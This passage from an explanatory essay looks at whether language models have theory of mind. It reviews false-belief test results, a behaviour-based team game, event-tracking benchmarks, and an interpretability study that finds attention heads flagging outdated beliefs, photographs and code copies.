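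The models' answers may also have been defensible. In Ullman's version, John looks around the room before the question. The new version leaves that sentence out, so readers learn only that Adu enters and doesn't know what happened while he was away. A reader could fairly answer that he walks in expecting to find the flower on the chest. Nobody gave these stories to people, so we don't know how many would give the same answer.

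Better evidence of a habit comes from a 2025 comparison, whose results de Haan and colleagues reproduce, that used reworded Sally-and-Anne stories, including some where the character's belief is true. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of the true-belief ones. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, got 38.5% of the false-belief questions right and 80.5% of the true-belief ones. With more reasoning effort, o3-mini's score rose from 62.5% to 99.5% on false beliefs and fell from 65.5% to 28.5% on true ones, as we would expect from a model that increasingly answers as if the character is mistaken. The full o1 model did somewhat better on true beliefs with more effort, so reasoning doesn't always have this effect.

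### Stating a belief and acting on it

Outside psychology laboratories, people rarely have to say where a character will look for an object, as the Sally-Anne test asks them to. They use what they know about others to decide what to do. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, March 2026) presents a game that requires models to do the same.

The model is one of four players, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. It reads a description of people who put objects into containers, move them, and enter or leave the room. It then learns which player must name the contents of a container for one point. Before that player answers, the model can give up half a point to tell or ask a player something, or it can pass without losing points. Suppose B sees an apple go into the bag and leaves, and D then replaces the apple with a ball. If B has to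 answer, the model should tell B about the ball, but if nobody had touched the apple, it should pass.

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 and ten people. The people did well on every task. The wording of the game was probably new to the models. In four open training corpora totalling about 4.6 trillion tokens, most of 12 distinctive phrases from the game were rare or absent, while "theory of mind" occurred about 179,000 times in the largest corpus alone. Similar games with different wording could still be in the models' training data.

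The best models were nearly perfect if they could write out their reasoning first. When they had to act immediately, most older ones did no better than chance, and some recent ones matched people on the tasks about other players. (Ackerman's summary has every such model older than GPT-5 failing every task, but a table in the same paper gives GPT-4o 90% on one of them.)

Ackerman then asked some of the more successful models about the same scenarios in words. In another version, the prompt replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. None of these models could write out their reasoning before responding. The averages cover six models for the questions in words and seven for the actions. A model that always chose the same action would score 50% on the actions.

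| What the model must work out | Question in words | Action | Action, with beliefs listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether its own information may be out of date | 61.5% | 53.2% | 91.9% |
| Whether its teammate knows what is in the container | 95.0% | 89.3% | 98.1% |
| What a mistaken teammate believes | 99.7% | – | – |
| Whether its teammate's belief is true or false | – | 64.3% | 97.4% |

The 99.7% and 64.3% scores come from different sets of stories, so the gap between them does not isolate the difference between stating and acting. The verbal question covered only stories in which the teammate is mistaken. The action task also included stories in which the teammate is right, and these accounted for much of the shortfall because the models tended to speak up anyway. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 gave up half a point to tell B about an orange that B had seen somebody put in the bag. On questions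 about the teammate's knowledge, where both formats were scored on the same kinds of scenario, the gap was only about six points.

So the hard part seems to be comparing B's belief with what is in the bag now. A model needs only the last thing B saw to say what B believes, but it must also make this comparison to decide whether to speak. When the prompt listed the beliefs, the models made the comparison almost perfectly, so they understood the rules and weren't simply too eager to help.

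Other results suggest that the recent models do keep track of beliefs. Extra events in a story barely changed their scores, but extra changes in who knew what lowered them. Oddly, though, the models could work out that B might have outdated information after leaving the room while others stayed, but not that they themselves might in the same situation. If they had one general method for working out who knows what, it should cover both cases.

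### Beliefs or bookkeeping

Newer benchmarks use longer stories with more characters, and models have done much worse than humans on them. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked whether these low scores reflect poor reasoning about beliefs or just trouble following events.

GPT-4o translated each story into a list of simple actions, such as opening a cupboard or telling somebody something. An ordinary program then carried out the actions one by one, rejected impossible ones, and recorded the state of the world after each step. GPT-4o answered the question from this record. MMToM-QA is about a person looking for things at home, and MuMa-ToM is about several people who act and talk.

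| Method | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reasons from the story | 61.4% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4o reasons from the list of actions | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o reasons from the program's record | 88.3% | 88.8% |
| People | 82.5% | 93.5% |

Yi and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks mainly test reading and event tracking, but that depends on what they count as event tracking. The program's record includes which objects each person has seen and which remarks each person has heard. In the story about Sally, knowing that she did not see the marble move gives most of the answer, so the program does part of what psychologists would call theory of mind.

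On MMToM-QA, the record helped mainly with questions about people's goals rather than their beliefs. GPT-4o's accuracy on goal questions rose from 43.5% with the story alone to 85.7% with the record, while its accuracy on belief questions rose from 85.3% to 91.0%. When Yi and colleagues examined 40 of the remaining errors on the two benchmarks, they attributed 27 to faulty reasoning from a correct record. A low score on such a benchmark is thus weak evidence that a model cannot reason about beliefs, but poor event tracking does not explain every failure.

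### Inside two models

In November 2026, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, looked for the computations that produce the answers. They considered three explanations:

- The model has a mechanism for reasoning about other minds.
- It has memorised the usual pattern of false-belief stories and their answers.
- It has a general mechanism that notices when a representation of any kind no longer matches the world.

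To tell these apart, they used tasks with the same structure as a false-belief story but no minds in them.

| Task | The representation is out of date | The representation is up to date |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane | Alice watches Bob move it |
| Photograph | A photographer takes a picture of the truck before Bob moves it | The photographer takes the picture afterwards |
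| Python code | b = a.copy(), and then a changes | b = a, and then a changes |

"a.copy()" makes a separate list that keeps the old values. With "b = a", both names refer to the same list, so changing a also changes b.

Most of the work was on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 1,920 attention heads, which are components that pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. The method tests what each head contributes:

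1. Run the model on a source prompt and store one head's output at the last token.
2. Run the model on a target prompt, but replace that head's output with the stored one.
3. Measure how far this moves the model towards the answer that the hypothesis predicts.
4. Repeat for every head, and average over many pairs of prompts.

With u for the raw score of an answer before softmax, the measure is

effect = [u(predicted) − u(correct)] with the replacement − [u(predicted) − u(correct)] without it

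Here "correct" means correct for the target prompt. The prompts are deliberately paired. Suppose in the source story the truck starts on Juniper Lane and Bob moves it to Elm Avenue without Alice's knowledge, so she will look on Juniper Lane. In the target story, the truck starts on Elm Avenue and Alice watches Bob move it to Juniper Lane, so she will again look on Juniper Lane. A head that carries only the answer would not change the model's answer, but one that carries the information that Alice's belief is out of date should push the model towards Elm Avenue, which is wrong for both stories.

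Sahin and colleagues found such heads mainly in layers 29 to 35 of the model's 48. A largely separate group, in layers 36 to 46, retrieved the answer. When both the state of the belief and the answer differed between the two stories, the sum of the two sets of effects predicted the result with a correlation of 0.98. They found a similar division between heads in a second model, Gemma 2 27B.

The heads that registered an outdated belief also registered outdated photographs and outdated copies of lists in code. Across all 1,920 heads, the effects in belief stories correlated at 0.76 with those for photographs and 0.87 with those for code. Sahin and colleagues averaged the "out of date" signal from each task and added it to 22 of these heads while the model read belief stories. The signal from other belief stories changed the difference between the two answers' raw scores by 20.9, enough to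 multiply the odds by about a billion. The photograph signal changed it by 23.2 and the code signal by 15.6. When the researchers shuffled the signals among the heads, the difference changed by less than 1.

A memorised plot about people leaving rooms should not help with Python lists, so the shared signal is good evidence that story patterns are not the whole explanation. But the signal is only partly shared. On photograph prompts, the signal from code had 23% of the effect of the photographs' own signal, and on code prompts, the signal from beliefs had 36% of the effect of the code's own signal.

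Sahin and colleagues also acknowledge that their three story templates were very regular, so the model could still be relying on a sufficiently abstract pattern, and that they can't rule out additional circuits specific to beliefs. They didn't test the heads on difficult stories. They cite a 2025 study that used a program to search for stories that models would get wrong, and GPT-4o scored 9% on those stories.

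### An ability more general than the test

The November result doesn't fit neatly into Niu and colleagues' contrast between memory and ability. The same signal works for beliefs, photographs and Python lists, and these tasks share hardly any n-grams, so the signal isn't a stored text. But Sahin and colleagues found nothing specific to understanding other minds, so the model seems to have acquired a real but broader ability.

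This doesn't matter on the behavioural account of ability as long as the model reliably gives the right answers, but it might on the process account. Brain imaging suggests that people have a region that responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs, which many researchers take as evidence of dedicated machinery for thinking about minds. Requiring such machinery in a model seems too strict. A shopkeeper can understand change even though she works it out by ordinary subtraction, which isn't specific to money.

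A more serious doubt is whether the shared mechanism does the social part of the task. To represent Alice's belief as out of date, a model must first infer that she couldn't see the truck move. In the code, the equivalent step is interpreting "a.copy()". These steps require quite different knowledge and may happen while the model is still processing the story. Sahin and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs only at the last token of the prompt, so their experiment could have missed these steps.

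GPT-4 seems to have failed at this earlier step in the story where Anna looks at the transparent container. A model could therefore have a sound general mechanism for comparing beliefs with the world but apply it to the wrong belief, because the story resembles hundreds of others in which the character is mistaken. Such a wrong answer would involve both an ability and a memorised pattern, as would many right answers.

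Researchers could check this by applying the same method to an open model that fails Ullman's transparent bag story. If the "out of date" signal is present even though Sam can see the popcorn, the model has made a mistake in working out what she sees. If the signal is absent and the model still answers "chocolate", the mistake comes later, when it retrieves the answer.
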